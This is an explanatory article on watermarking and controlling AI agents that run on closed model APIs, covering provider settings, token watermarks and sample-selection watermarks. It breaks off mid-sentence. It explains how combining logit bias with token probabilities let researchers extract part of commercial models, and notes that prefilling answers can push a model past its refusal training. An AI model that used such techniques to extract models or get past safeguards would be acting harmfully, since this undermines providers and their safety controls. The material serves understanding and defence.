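# Watermarking and controlling AI agents through closed model APIs

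## How an AI agent makes a decision, and who can change it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. After each action, such as searching a database, editing a file or making a payment, the model receives the result and chooses again. Many agents run on another company's model. The agent's developer sends text to that model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests between programs, and receives text back. The developer cannot change the model and sees little of how it arrives at an answer.

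Researchers have tried to watermark and control agents from that position. Watermarking an agent means leaving a hidden statistical trace in its text or choices, so that the owner can later show whose agent it was. Controlling an agent means changing or stopping what it does. How far either is possible depends on who can access which part of the agent's decision process.

Four parties may influence an AI agent's decision. The model provider runs the model and sells access to it. The agent developer builds the agent. A hosting platform may supply the software in which customers assemble and run agents, and the user sets the task. One company can fill several of these roles, but few are model providers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and found that almost all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only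 those three companies and some Chinese developers ran their own models.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a travel company runs an agent with three tools: search, book and pay. A user wants a flight to Lisbon on 14 May for under 200 euros. The agent has searched once and found two flights, and it must decide what to do next.

The wrapper, the developer's own code around the model, first assembles a prompt containing the developer's instructions, descriptions of the three tools, the user's request, and the earlier search with its result. The developer writes only part of this prompt. In OpenAI's coding agent, for example, the client supplies the instructions and tool definitions, while OpenAI's server sets the order of the opening items and controls the system message, which outranks anything from the developer or the user (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

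The provider's server then turns the prompt into tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the model's vocabulary. For every token in that vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, the model computes a score called a logit. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_i e^{l_i}}$$

Here $l_k$ is the logit of token $k$. Suppose the next token is the name of a tool. If book, search and pay have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and every other token has a much lower logit, the three tools have probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

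In the next step, decoding, the server either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one. It adds the token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the following token. If it draws "book", the model then generates the flight number, date and passenger as named fields in JSON, a text format. The API passes the finished call to the wrapper as a structured request.

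The tool has not run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The wrapper reads the tool name and the fields, contacts the airline and receives a confirmation or an error. It adds that result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which computes the next step. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. According to Bolin, a single request can lead to hundreds of calls before then.

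*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deciding what to do next from carrying it out. Choosing to book a flight rather than search is the planning decision, and filling in the flight number and the passenger's name is part of its execution. The agent's trajectory is its full sequence of observations and actions.

### Four places to intervene

Someone who wanted this agent to act differently, or to leave a trace, could step in at four places.

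| Place | What can change there | Who controls it when the model is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training, and with them every probability | Model provider |
| Decoding | How probabilities become tokens | Model provider, apart from any settings it opens to customers |
| Prompt | What the model works from | Mostly the agent developer, with parts from the provider, the platform and the user |
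| Action | Whether a tool call runs, and in what form | Whoever runs the tool, usually the agent developer |

The provider could retrain the model to book less readily, or raise the probability of "search" during decoding. The travel company can do neither. It can instruct the agent in the prompt never to pay before the user confirms, but the model may not comply. It can also have the wrapper block any payment above 200 euros, whatever the model produces.

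The developer does not always control even the action stage. Anthropic offers tools for web search, web page retrieval and code execution that run on its own servers. These tools have usually already run by the time the developer's application receives the response, so the wrapper cannot block them.

A hosting platform divides control further. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, where a business builds an agent by filling in templates. The platform selects an OpenAI model automatically, and the business decides which actions need a person's approval. Neither fully controls or sees what the other contributes, and the business cannot inspect the model at all. With ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, OpenAI holds both the model and the wrapper, but it has little control over the outside websites and services that the agent deals with.

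These positions differ in what each party can see and change. A party with white-box access can inspect the model's weights and token probabilities and alter decoding. The OpenStamp watermark for open models needs those probabilities, a requirement that *OpenStamp* (2026) justifies on the ground that model owners typically have white-box access to their own models. That reasoning holds for owners, but a company that rents its model has black-box access, meaning it sends inputs and receives outputs without seeing the weights, token probabilities or sampling. Real APIs are slightly less closed than this because providers expose a few settings.

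With grey-box visibility, the user of a finished agent sees its actions and final answer but not its reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Protecting Agentic Systems' Intellectual Property via Watermarking*, found this on most of the commercial platforms they surveyed, which disclose tool use for billing and hide the rest. The booking agent can therefore be a grey box to its customers while the model it runs on is a black box to the agent's developer.

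### Marking a decision and controlling it

*LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical rival that connects to someone else's flight-booking agent through its API and sells the service under a new name, editing the displayed steps to disguise the source. The original developer can send requests to the rival's product but cannot look inside it. If the agent's choices carried a statistical mark, the developer could collect enough of them to show that they came from its agent.

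Such a mark would not prevent any bookings. A spending limit in the wrapper would, but it would not show whose agent made the attempt. Control and watermarking also require different access. A control at the action stage does not depend on how the model reached its choice. A mark has to be added while more than one acceptable choice is still open, and it has to survive in whatever record the owner later obtains.

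### The simplest token watermark

Watermarks for language models began with text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme that most later work builds on or is compared with. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

Before the model produces each token, the watermarking code hashes the previous token to get a random-looking number. If the hash uses a secret key, only the key's holder can repeat the calculation. The code uses this number to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a fixed boost, δ, to the logit of every green token, and decoding proceeds as usual. The text therefore tends to contain more green tokens, but readers don't notice any favoured words because the split changes with the preceding token.

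To test a text, the key's holder rebuilds the lists and counts. Let $T$ be the number of tokens, $G$ the number that are green and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Text from someone ignorant of the lists should contain about γ$T$ green tokens. The z-statistic measures the excess in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With half the vocabulary green, 16 tokens of unmarked text should include 8 green ones on average. If all 16 are green, the excess is 8 and the standard deviation is 2, so z is 4. Unmarked text scores above 4 about three times in 100,000. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and 28 of 36 tokens are green where chance predicts 9. That gives a z above 7, and they estimate the probability of such a result by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion.

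Testing for the watermark requires only the text and the key, not the model. Embedding it requires access to the decoder, because the boost must be added to the logits before the softmax. A developer with black-box access could therefore test any text for the watermark but could not embed it.

### Why the scheme suits tool calls badly

Even a provider that controls decoding would have little room to watermark a tool call. A watermark acts where several tokens are plausible, and so where entropy (the uncertainty of a choice, measured in bits) is high. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, notes that a near-deterministic choice gives a watermark "nothing to shift". *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that only a minority of tokens in a model's reasoning have high entropy, while word endings and fragments of code are close to fixed. *WaterMod* (2025) measured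 lower entropy in code and mathematics than in ordinary prose, and *SSG* (2026) lists JSON, the usual format of tool calls, among the typical low-entropy outputs.

Suppose a call to `book` takes 20 tokens, 3 of which are open, and the decoder turns all 3 green. The other 17 each have an even chance of being green whatever the decoder does. The expected green count is then 11.5, compared with 10 by chance, which gives a z-score of 0.67. Pooling the tokens from about 36 such calls would raise the expected z-score to 4.

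Changing the few open tokens is also risky. Wang and colleagues argue that watermarking a tool call corrupts its strict syntax and breaks the call. This is a serious problem for the strictest form of the scheme, which bans red tokens outright. The boosted form mostly avoids it. If "book" had started with a logit of 10, it would keep 99.9 per cent of the probability even with a boost of 2 for "search". The boosted form can still alter content that the model was unsure of, such as the date when a user has been vague about it. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) found that many tokens carrying facts were uncertain enough for a watermark to alter them, even under a scheme that spares low-entropy positions.

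The watermark also attaches to individual tokens, when it should attach to the agent's decision. In *Agent Guide*, Huang, Yang and Zhou (2025) give the example of a social media agent that decides to bookmark a post. The model may write "bookmarking" as two tokens, "book" and "marking", and each gets its own colour, so the decision as a whole has none. For the travel agent, "book" may be green after one token and red after another, so the same choice can count for the watermark at one step and against it at the next. An, Park and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* that the bias mostly affects surface wording.

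The boost can, however, change a decision that depends entirely on a single token. Suppose the logits are again 2, 1 and 0, with "search" on the green list, the other two tokens on the red list and a boost of 2. The probability of searching again rises from 24 to 71 per cent, although the boost has nothing to do with the flights.

Most of the marked text then disappears. Before a call, a model commonly writes reasoning about the last result, and a token watermark would have the most freedom there. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool returns its output. But the wrapper executes only the call. A sentence comparing the two Lisbon flights does not appear in the airline's records, and under grey-box visibility the customer never receives it either. The customer does receive the final answer, but it is often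 too short for a reliable test, as Wang and colleagues point out.

A token watermark can still be useful on an agent whose full text survives. In *Is This Your Agent?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used three sets of customer-service and business tasks to test a version that carries an identifier. With agents that had no memory between tasks, they recovered 87 to 93 per cent of the identifier's bits. With the watermark, these agents' success rate fell from 38.6 to 27.3 per cent on 150 telecom tasks and from 67.5 to 57.5 per cent on 40 retail tasks, and stayed at 14 per cent on 100 tasks from a sales and customer-records benchmark. The retail drop amounts to four tasks and could be chance. The telecom drop is harder to attribute to chance, because success also fell in the three other configurations tested, which let the agent carry over memories or lessons from earlier tasks.

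An agent's planning decision leaves more room for a watermark than the JSON that expresses it. In *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 600 tool-use tasks each and prompted them at every step for the probability of taking each option. Average uncertainty ranged from 1.32 to 1.99 bits per step depending on the model, about the same as an even choice among 2.5 to 4 tools. These probabilities come from the models' written answers and may differ from how often the models actually choose each option. If they are roughly accurate, a developer could place a watermark in the choice of tool, which the wrapper can change and which remains visible after the surrounding text is gone.

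## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers change

The travel company's wrapper can alter a tool call after the model has produced it. To influence the call earlier, the company can only use the settings its model provider offers. During 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all removed settings from their strongest models, including those that control how a model samples tokens.

### What each setting does

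Fine-tuning is the most extensive change customers can make, because it changes the model's weights. The customer uploads examples of good answers, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them. The customer can then call that version by name, but it stays on the provider's servers.

Token probabilities show how close a decision was. APIs usually report them as logarithms, called logprobs. OpenAI's older Chat Completions API can return logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. With this setting, the travel company would see that "book" had a probability of 67 per cent and "search" 24 per cent, whereas the text alone would show only "book".

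Logit bias comes closest to giving the customer access to the decoder. The customer chooses some tokens and a number between −100 and 100 for each, and the server adds those numbers to the tokens' logits before it samples. If the travel company asks the model to name the next tool in one word and adds 2 to the logit of "search", the chance of searching rises from 24 to 71 per cent, the same increase as under the green-list watermark. To imitate that watermark over a long text, the company would have to send a new request for each token, because the green list changes after every token while the bias stays fixed for the whole request.

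Sampling parameters act on all tokens at once. Temperature, written $T$, divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

If the logits for book, search and pay are 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives book a probability of 67 per cent. A temperature of 0.5 raises it to 87 per cent, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51 per cent. The top_p setting discards unlikely tokens. At 0.9, the server keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90 per cent. At a temperature of 1, book and search together reach 91 per cent, so the agent cannot choose pay. The top_k setting instead keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

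Prefill lets the customer write the beginning of the model's answer. The travel company could write a tool call up to just before the tool's name and let the model complete it. Some watermarking methods that involve choosing among samples also need prefill, so that the model continues from the chosen sample.

An API may also return several answers to one request. Chat Completions has a setting for up to 128. Without such a setting, a customer can send the same request repeatedly, but has to send the whole input again each time. Finally, an API may show the model's reasoning, where a developer can look for alternatives to the action the model took.

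### The flagship models in late 2026

The table covers one flagship model from each provider and gives its release date. The entries on fine-tuning Claude and Gemini come from a May 2026 news article, and the entry on Gemini's token probabilities comes from developers' reports. All other entries come from the providers' documentation.

| Control | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, 17 November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google, 13 October 2026) |
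|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No; OpenAI is closing its self-serve service | Offered for Claude through Amazon Bedrock in May 2026, models not named | Offered for Gemini through Vertex AI in May 2026, models not named |
| Token probabilities | Not supported | No setting | Developers reported losing them in Gemini 3 |
| Logit bias | Only in Chat Completions, where this model cannot call tools | No setting | No change in Google's changelog |
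| Sampling parameters | Not supported | Customers must leave them out; some values cause an error | Deprecated in July 2026 |
| Prefill | No setting | Causes an error | No change in Google's changelog |
| Several answers per request | Only in Chat Completions, where this model cannot call tools | No setting | No change in Google's changelog |
| Visible reasoning | Customers who store it themselves hold it in encrypted form | Hidden by default in Claude models since Opus 4.7, with summaries on request | No change in Google's changelog |

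OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists temperature, top_p and token probabilities as unsupported in both of the company's APIs. Support for logit bias and multiple answers is less clear. The Chat Completions reference still describes them, with a warning that support varies by model. But GPT-6.2 Astra can call tools only through the newer Responses API, so these two settings are of little use to agent developers even if the model accepts them.

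Besides removing settings from Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic lets the model determine when and how much to reason. Requests to switch reasoning off fail, and customers can choose only among five levels of effort.

The Gemini entries are the least certain. Google announced no change to logit bias, prefill, multiple answers or visible reasoning between December 2025 and the release of Gemini 4 Argon, but that doesn't show which of them work on the new model.

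### How Anthropic closed its API

Anthropic introduced its first restriction in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which let customers set temperature or top_p, but not both in the same request. Anthropic then removed prefill in Claude Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.7 brought a larger change in April 2026. The API began returning an error for any non-default value of temperature, top_p or top_k, and stopped returning the text of the model's reasoning unless the customer asked for a summary. *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a post on a developers' forum, objected to the lack of warning and called the change a "same-day hard cutover". The post also asked how to replace a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose the most likely token every time and so gives nearly repeatable output. Developers use that setting in testing because it helps them distinguish the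 effects of changes to their code from random variation.

Opus 5 kept these limits and switched reasoning on by default. Developers can switch it off only at the lower three of the five effort levels. Anthropic's API returns the reasoning as a block with a signature and, by default, no text. When the wrapper sends back a tool's result, it must include that block unchanged. If the wrapper edits the blocks, reorders them or drops only some of them, the API rejects the whole request.

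The Fable models restrict customers further. On Fable 5.1, Anthropic rejects requests that force the model to call a tool, whether any tool or a particular one, so the travel company can no longer require a search at a given step. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Fable 5.1 also ties each reasoning block to the exact conversation that came before it. Anthropic calls this rule "preserved thinking". It applied the rule to Fable 5.1 only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, but to Fable 5.2 for every account.

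### How OpenAI restored some settings and removed them again

OpenAI's first GPT-5 models, released in August 2025, returned an error for any request that set temperature or top_p or asked for token probabilities. GPT-5.1 restored all three options that November, and GPT-5.2 kept them in December. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, both models accept these settings only when the customer sets reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without a separate stage of reasoning.

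A model that reasons before acting will usually choose better on a hard task, but an agent developer can see the probabilities of its choices only when reasoning is off. Turning reasoning off also changes how the model decides, so these probabilities may not match the ones it would have after reasoning. A travel agent that gives "book" a probability of 67 per cent without reasoning might give "search" 99 per cent after reasoning about the user's budget.

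The restored settings were not always reliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that requests for token probabilities had begun to fail on GPT-5.2 even with reasoning off, while the same requests worked on GPT-5.1. A reply called similar errors on GPT-5.4 a fault that needed fixing. According to another forum post, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a request that sets a temperature but omits the reasoning setting, while GPT-5.5 rejects it. The results differ because GPT-5.5, unlike GPT-5.4, reasons at medium effort by default.

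With the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's most capable model no longer lets customers turn off reasoning (the "none" level), set custom sampling values or request token probabilities, according to the company's *Changelog*. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol, released on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, can run without reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol, which succeeded GPT-6 Sol a week after its release, cannot run without reasoning.

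OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the setup that leaves customers the most control. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call tools through Chat Completions if reasoning is off, and in that mode they accept temperature, top_p and requests for token probabilities. Chat Completions also has documented options for logit bias and multiple answers. A developer who wants to read or change the probabilities of a tool choice on a current OpenAI model could therefore try GPT-6 Luna, the company's cheapest model. Luna is much less capable than the flagship, and OpenAI recommends it for focused, high-volume tasks.

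Staying on an older model only postpones the problem, because OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April.

GPT-6.2 also restricts how developers can edit a conversation's history. If the wrapper changes an earlier instruction or tool call, the Responses API drops the model's stored reasoning. The agent keeps running, but OpenAI warns that its answers can get worse and that it may use tokens repeating earlier work. Any method that marks or steers an agent by rewriting its history now carries these risks.

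### How Google's settings lost their effect

On 21 July 2026 Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and deprecated temperature, top_p and top_k. The three settings have no effect in Gemini 3.6 Flash.

For an experimenter, a setting that the provider ignores can be worse than an error. Suppose the travel company raises the temperature to get a varied set of plans from repeated requests. Anthropic's API would reject the request, and the company would know at once. If a provider ignores the setting, the company receives ordinary samples and may conclude that its method does not work. This can also happen with Claude models when a customer reaches them through an intermediary. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the service ignores the three parameters for that model.

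Google also moved some customers to the new behaviour automatically. Since 8 October 2026, it has answered requests for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 3.6 Flash, so developers who had stayed with the older model to control the temperature can no longer control it.

### The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

Fine-tuning was the only way for a developer to put a mark or a habit into the model itself through an API. The travel company could have trained its agent on thousands of bookings in which the agent preferred one of two equivalent steps. The preference would then have been part of the weights, so the agent would have needed no later instruction to show it.

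OpenAI expanded its fine-tuning service on 7 May 2025 by launching reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grading program scores the model's answers and training favours the ones that score well. On 7 May 2026 it told customers that it was closing the self-serve platform. It first shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July 2026 it stopped new training for customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

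Those last jobs may have little use, because a fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model. A developer wrote in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that OpenAI allowed ordinary fine-tuning only on GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model for shutdown in October 2026, and the other two GPT-4.1 models for 14 January 2027. A customer who trains one of those two on the final day will have eight days to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

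Companies could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock, according to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). Sawers did not list the eligible models, so customers may not be able to fine-tune either company's flagship model.

### What token probabilities gave away

Providers have explained few of these decisions. The best-documented danger comes from returning token probabilities, especially when customers can also set logit bias. Carlini and colleagues used the two settings together to recover part of several commercial models (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

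The attack exploits the last step of a language model's computation. By that point the model has condensed the whole prompt into a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is known as the hidden dimension. It multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the result is the list of logits:

$$l = W h$$

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while the hidden dimension $d$ is only a few thousand, so each list of 100,000 logits depends on only $d$ numbers. If an attacker collects the lists for more than $d$ different prompts, only $d$ of them will be linearly independent. The attacker can find $d$ by arranging the lists in a table and computing its singular value decomposition, which also gives the matrix $W$ up to an unknown $d$-by-$d$ transformation.

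The APIs reported probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but an attacker could use logit bias to recover the rest. Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 2 and an obscure one has −9. The attacker adds 12 to the obscure token's logit, raising it to 3, so the API now reports that token too. Its log probability is 1 higher than the other token's, and subtracting the bias of 12 gives −11, the true difference between the logits. The attacker repeats this for the rest of the vocabulary.

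Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire final matrix of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than 20 dollars, and established that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its full matrix would cost under 2,000 dollars. The final layer alone is not enough to run a copy of a model, but OpenAI had not published these matrices or dimensions.

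In response, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder. One defence Carlini and colleagues proposed was to refuse any request that both sets a logit bias and asks for token probabilities.

This history gives providers a clear reason to restrict those two settings, but it explains less about the removals of 2025 and 2026, because the attack does not use temperature or prefill. OpenAI also still supports token probabilities on some GPT-6 models when reasoning is off, so it evidently does not consider them too dangerous to release at all. The requirement that reasoning be off suggests a different concern.

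### Copying and hidden reasoning

That concern may be distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ordinary answers are enough to do this, but probabilities and reasoning make each answer more useful. The new model learns from the single word "book" that booking was the choice. If it is also trained on the probabilities, 67 per cent for booking, 24 for searching and 9 for paying, it learns that searching was a reasonable alternative and paying was not. It learns from a written chain of reasoning how to make similar decisions on other tasks.

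OpenAI has acknowledged a commercial motive for hiding reasoning. When it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it wrote in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that it had weighed competitive advantage, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning. The evidence for Anthropic is more indirect. gentic.news reports that asking Claude Fable 5 to show its reasoning in its answer can trigger a refusal in a category called "reasoning_extraction", which suggests that Anthropic doesn't hide reasoning only to shorten responses.

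Distillation does not explain the loss of the sampling parameters, because someone copying a model can collect millions of answers at the default temperature. It also does not explain why Anthropic removed prefill. In its guides, Anthropic recommends system prompt instructions as a replacement and does not connect the change with copying. Two other reasons for removing prefill are plausible, though both are inferences. One is safety, because a customer who writes the first words of a compliant answer can sometimes lead a model past its refusal training. The other is the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem before the visible answer begins and so fit badly with an answer that the customer has already started.

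### Cost, quality and simplicity

OpenAI gave the clearest explanation of any provider, and it concerned fine-tuning. In an email that Sawers quotes, it told developers that newer models follow instructions better, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". One customer posting in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, and another developer blamed a shortage of computing power. These explanations are compatible, since a service that few customers use is an obvious place to save.

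Providers also give practical reasons for their rules on stored reasoning. Anthropic says that unchanged reasoning blocks let its servers reuse work from earlier requests (caching), which lowers cost and response time. OpenAI says the same and adds that a model does worse when it loses its earlier reasoning. Neither caching nor better performance requires the provider to keep the reasoning unreadable.

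Providers most likely fix the temperature because they want one well-tested way of running each model. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they act, so small errors have many chances to occur. If a high temperature added a one-in-a-thousand risk of a serious slip at each token, a chain of 2,000 tokens would have an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one. Fixing the temperature avoids such failures and the complaints that follow. OpenAI's suggested substitutes fit this explanation. For customers who can no longer set temperature or top_p, it recommends settings for reasoning depth, verbosity and maximum length, which change how much the model thinks and writes but don't directly control which action it picks.

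### How many agents this affects

The AI Agent Index supports the view that closed models dominate, because the agents it covers rely heavily on GPT, Claude and Gemini. Its data need two corrections before they can be used to work out how many developers lack access.

First, some of those agents, such as ChatGPT Agent, belong to the model providers, whom these limits do not affect. Second, the index counts prominent products and does not measure how much people use each one. It leaves out agents that companies build for their own staff, for which an open model may be attractive because the data stays inside the company. The index therefore shows that well-known agents normally depend on closed models, but it does not show what share of all agents or agent activity relies on them.

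Few developers appear to train their own models. Sawers cites Laurie Voss, whose company, Arize, makes monitoring tools for AI systems. Voss sees the field splitting into a few firms that continuously train models on data from their own products, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, and everyone else, who now improve the prompts, tools and tests around the model instead. This is one industry figure's impression, and Arize sells to the second group, but it agrees with the index's findings.

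### Running an open-weight model instead

A developer can avoid all of these limits by choosing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The travel company could run such a model on its own servers and read the logit of every token before the model samples "book" or "search". The company could add a green-list boost, change the temperature, write the start of an answer, generate a hundred plans and keep one, and read the reasoning in full. It could also use the OpenStamp watermark.

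Fine-tuning also remains possible and need not be expensive. Sawers mentions LoRA, a technique that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix $W$, LoRA learns two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing the original weights in compressed form.

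A company that chooses an open model for this freedom usually gets a less capable one, because the strongest models on sale are closed. A company whose agent books flights may hardly notice the difference. It matters more in coding, where customers compare products by the hardest task each can finish.

The developer must also pay for and maintain the servers. Many companies avoid this by renting an open-weight model from a hosting firm, but then they are using an API again, and the host decides which settings they can change. Unlike customers of a closed model, they can switch hosts or run the model themselves without changing models.

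## Watermarking a closed model's output by choosing among samples

A customer without access to a model's decoding can still watermark its output by requesting several complete answers and using a secret key to choose one. This watermark costs more and is weaker than a provider's, but it belongs to the customer.

### The watermarks that providers add

Google marks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) describes it as a tree of pairwise contests, like a knockout tournament to choose each token. The entrants are tokens drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter many times. In each round, a function of a secret key and the recent text gives every token a 0 or a 1. The token with the higher number wins each pairing, a random draw settles ties, and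 the last token left goes into the text. A tournament of 30 rounds would need more than a billion entrants, but a server that has the token probabilities can calculate the outcome without drawing them.

Google holds the key, so customers cannot use it to mark or test anything. Google has released the code for developers, but it works on logits, so it needs a model that the developer runs.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text with Anthropic's own key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the marked models and says the mark also covers text from the API. On older models that still accept a temperature setting, such as Opus 4.6, a non-default value can make the mark unreliable. This may be another reason for Anthropic to keep such settings closed. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer,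 more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was extending its own marking to text in the EU.

These marks show which company's model probably wrote a text, but not whose agent used the model. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark does not identify a user or an organisation. If the travel company and a rival that copied its agent both use Claude, their texts carry the same mark. Customers also have limited ways to check for these marks. Anthropic offers detection in a private preview to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and to selected companies that must check their own output. Google previewed a detection service with selected testers such as Shutterstock and Canva, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

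### What the EU requires

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their text marks to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The Act defines a provider as any company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The travel company is therefore the provider of its agent, even though it rents the model. It may rely on the model provider's mark but remains responsible for showing that it complies, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

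The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that day, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. The later date comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amendment that the law firm Lewis Silkin summarises in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

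Article 50's marking duty covers content, not actions. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude web requests, browser actions, reasoning, and messages sent only between machines. The travel agent's call to the airline therefore needs no mark, but the message telling the customer about the booking normally does.

In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the developer of a small EU-based game reported finding no definite statement from Google on whether it watermarks text from its API. A reply on the same forum first gave the wrong answer, then correctly said that Google does watermark that text.

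### Drawing several answers and keeping one

Bahri and Wieting at Google DeepMind designed a watermark that customers can add themselves. The travel company would send the same prompt $m$ times to get $m$ candidate answers, then split each answer into overlapping runs of four tokens. If every word were one token, "I found two flights to Lisbon" would contain the runs "I found two flights", "found two flights to" and "two flights to Lisbon".

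The company then hashes each run together with its secret key and uses the result to generate a number between 0 and 1. The same run always gives the same number, but nobody without the key can predict it. When several candidates share a run, the company keeps it for one of them, picked at random, and drops it for the others.

Next, the company adds up the numbers for each candidate. Longer candidates tend to have larger sums, so it converts each sum into a percentile $u$, the share of random sums with the same number of terms that would be lower. Before selection, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The company returns the candidate with the highest score. For a long text, it can do this in chunks of at most $k$ tokens, each time asking the model to continue from the last chunk chosen.

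To test a text later, the company cuts it into runs in the same way, counts each distinct run once and computes the percentile again. Marked text tends to score close to 1. An unmarked text has a one in a thousand chance of scoring above 0.999 if its runs are independent. The test needs the key and the text, but not the model.

Because the scheme needs only samples, more than one company can watermark the same text. If a travel site buys text that a service has already watermarked, the site can add a second watermark. Each company can test for its own watermark without knowing the other's key.

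### Correcting for repeated candidates

Samples of short outputs often repeat. If four samples contain "book" three times and "search" once, an unweighted choice between the two distinct answers would give each an even chance, although the model produced "book" more often, so over many steps the agent would search too often.

Bahri and Wieting correct for this by raising each score to a power that depends on the number of copies. If candidate $i$ appears $c_i$ times among the $m$ samples, the winner is

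$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; u_i^{\,m/c_i}$$

Say "book" has a score of 0.6 and "search" 0.7. The corrected scores are $0.6^{4/3} \approx 0.51$ for "book" and $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$ for "search", so "book" wins despite its lower original score.

The correction gives each candidate exactly the right chance. A uniform score raised to the power $m/c_i$ has a probability of $x^{c_i/m}$ of being at most $x$. The chance that candidate $i$ beats all the others is then

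$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_0^1 \frac{c_i}{m}\,x^{c_i/m-1}\prod_{j\neq i}x^{c_j/m}\,dx = \frac{c_i}{m}$$

because the counts add up to $m$ and the powers of $x$ cancel. "Book" therefore wins three times in four, which is its share of the samples. That share equals the model's own probability on average, so the scheme is distribution-preserving. A similar earlier algorithm, WaterMax, also returns the highest-scoring sample but lacks this property, according to Bahri and Wieting.

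The guarantee holds on average over all possible keys, and it assumes that the runs are independent. Bahri and Wieting acknowledge that reusing one key often breaks such assumptions in practice.

### Guarantees and results for text

Bahri and Wieting measure detection by the AUROC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the scheme picks one token at a time, they prove that

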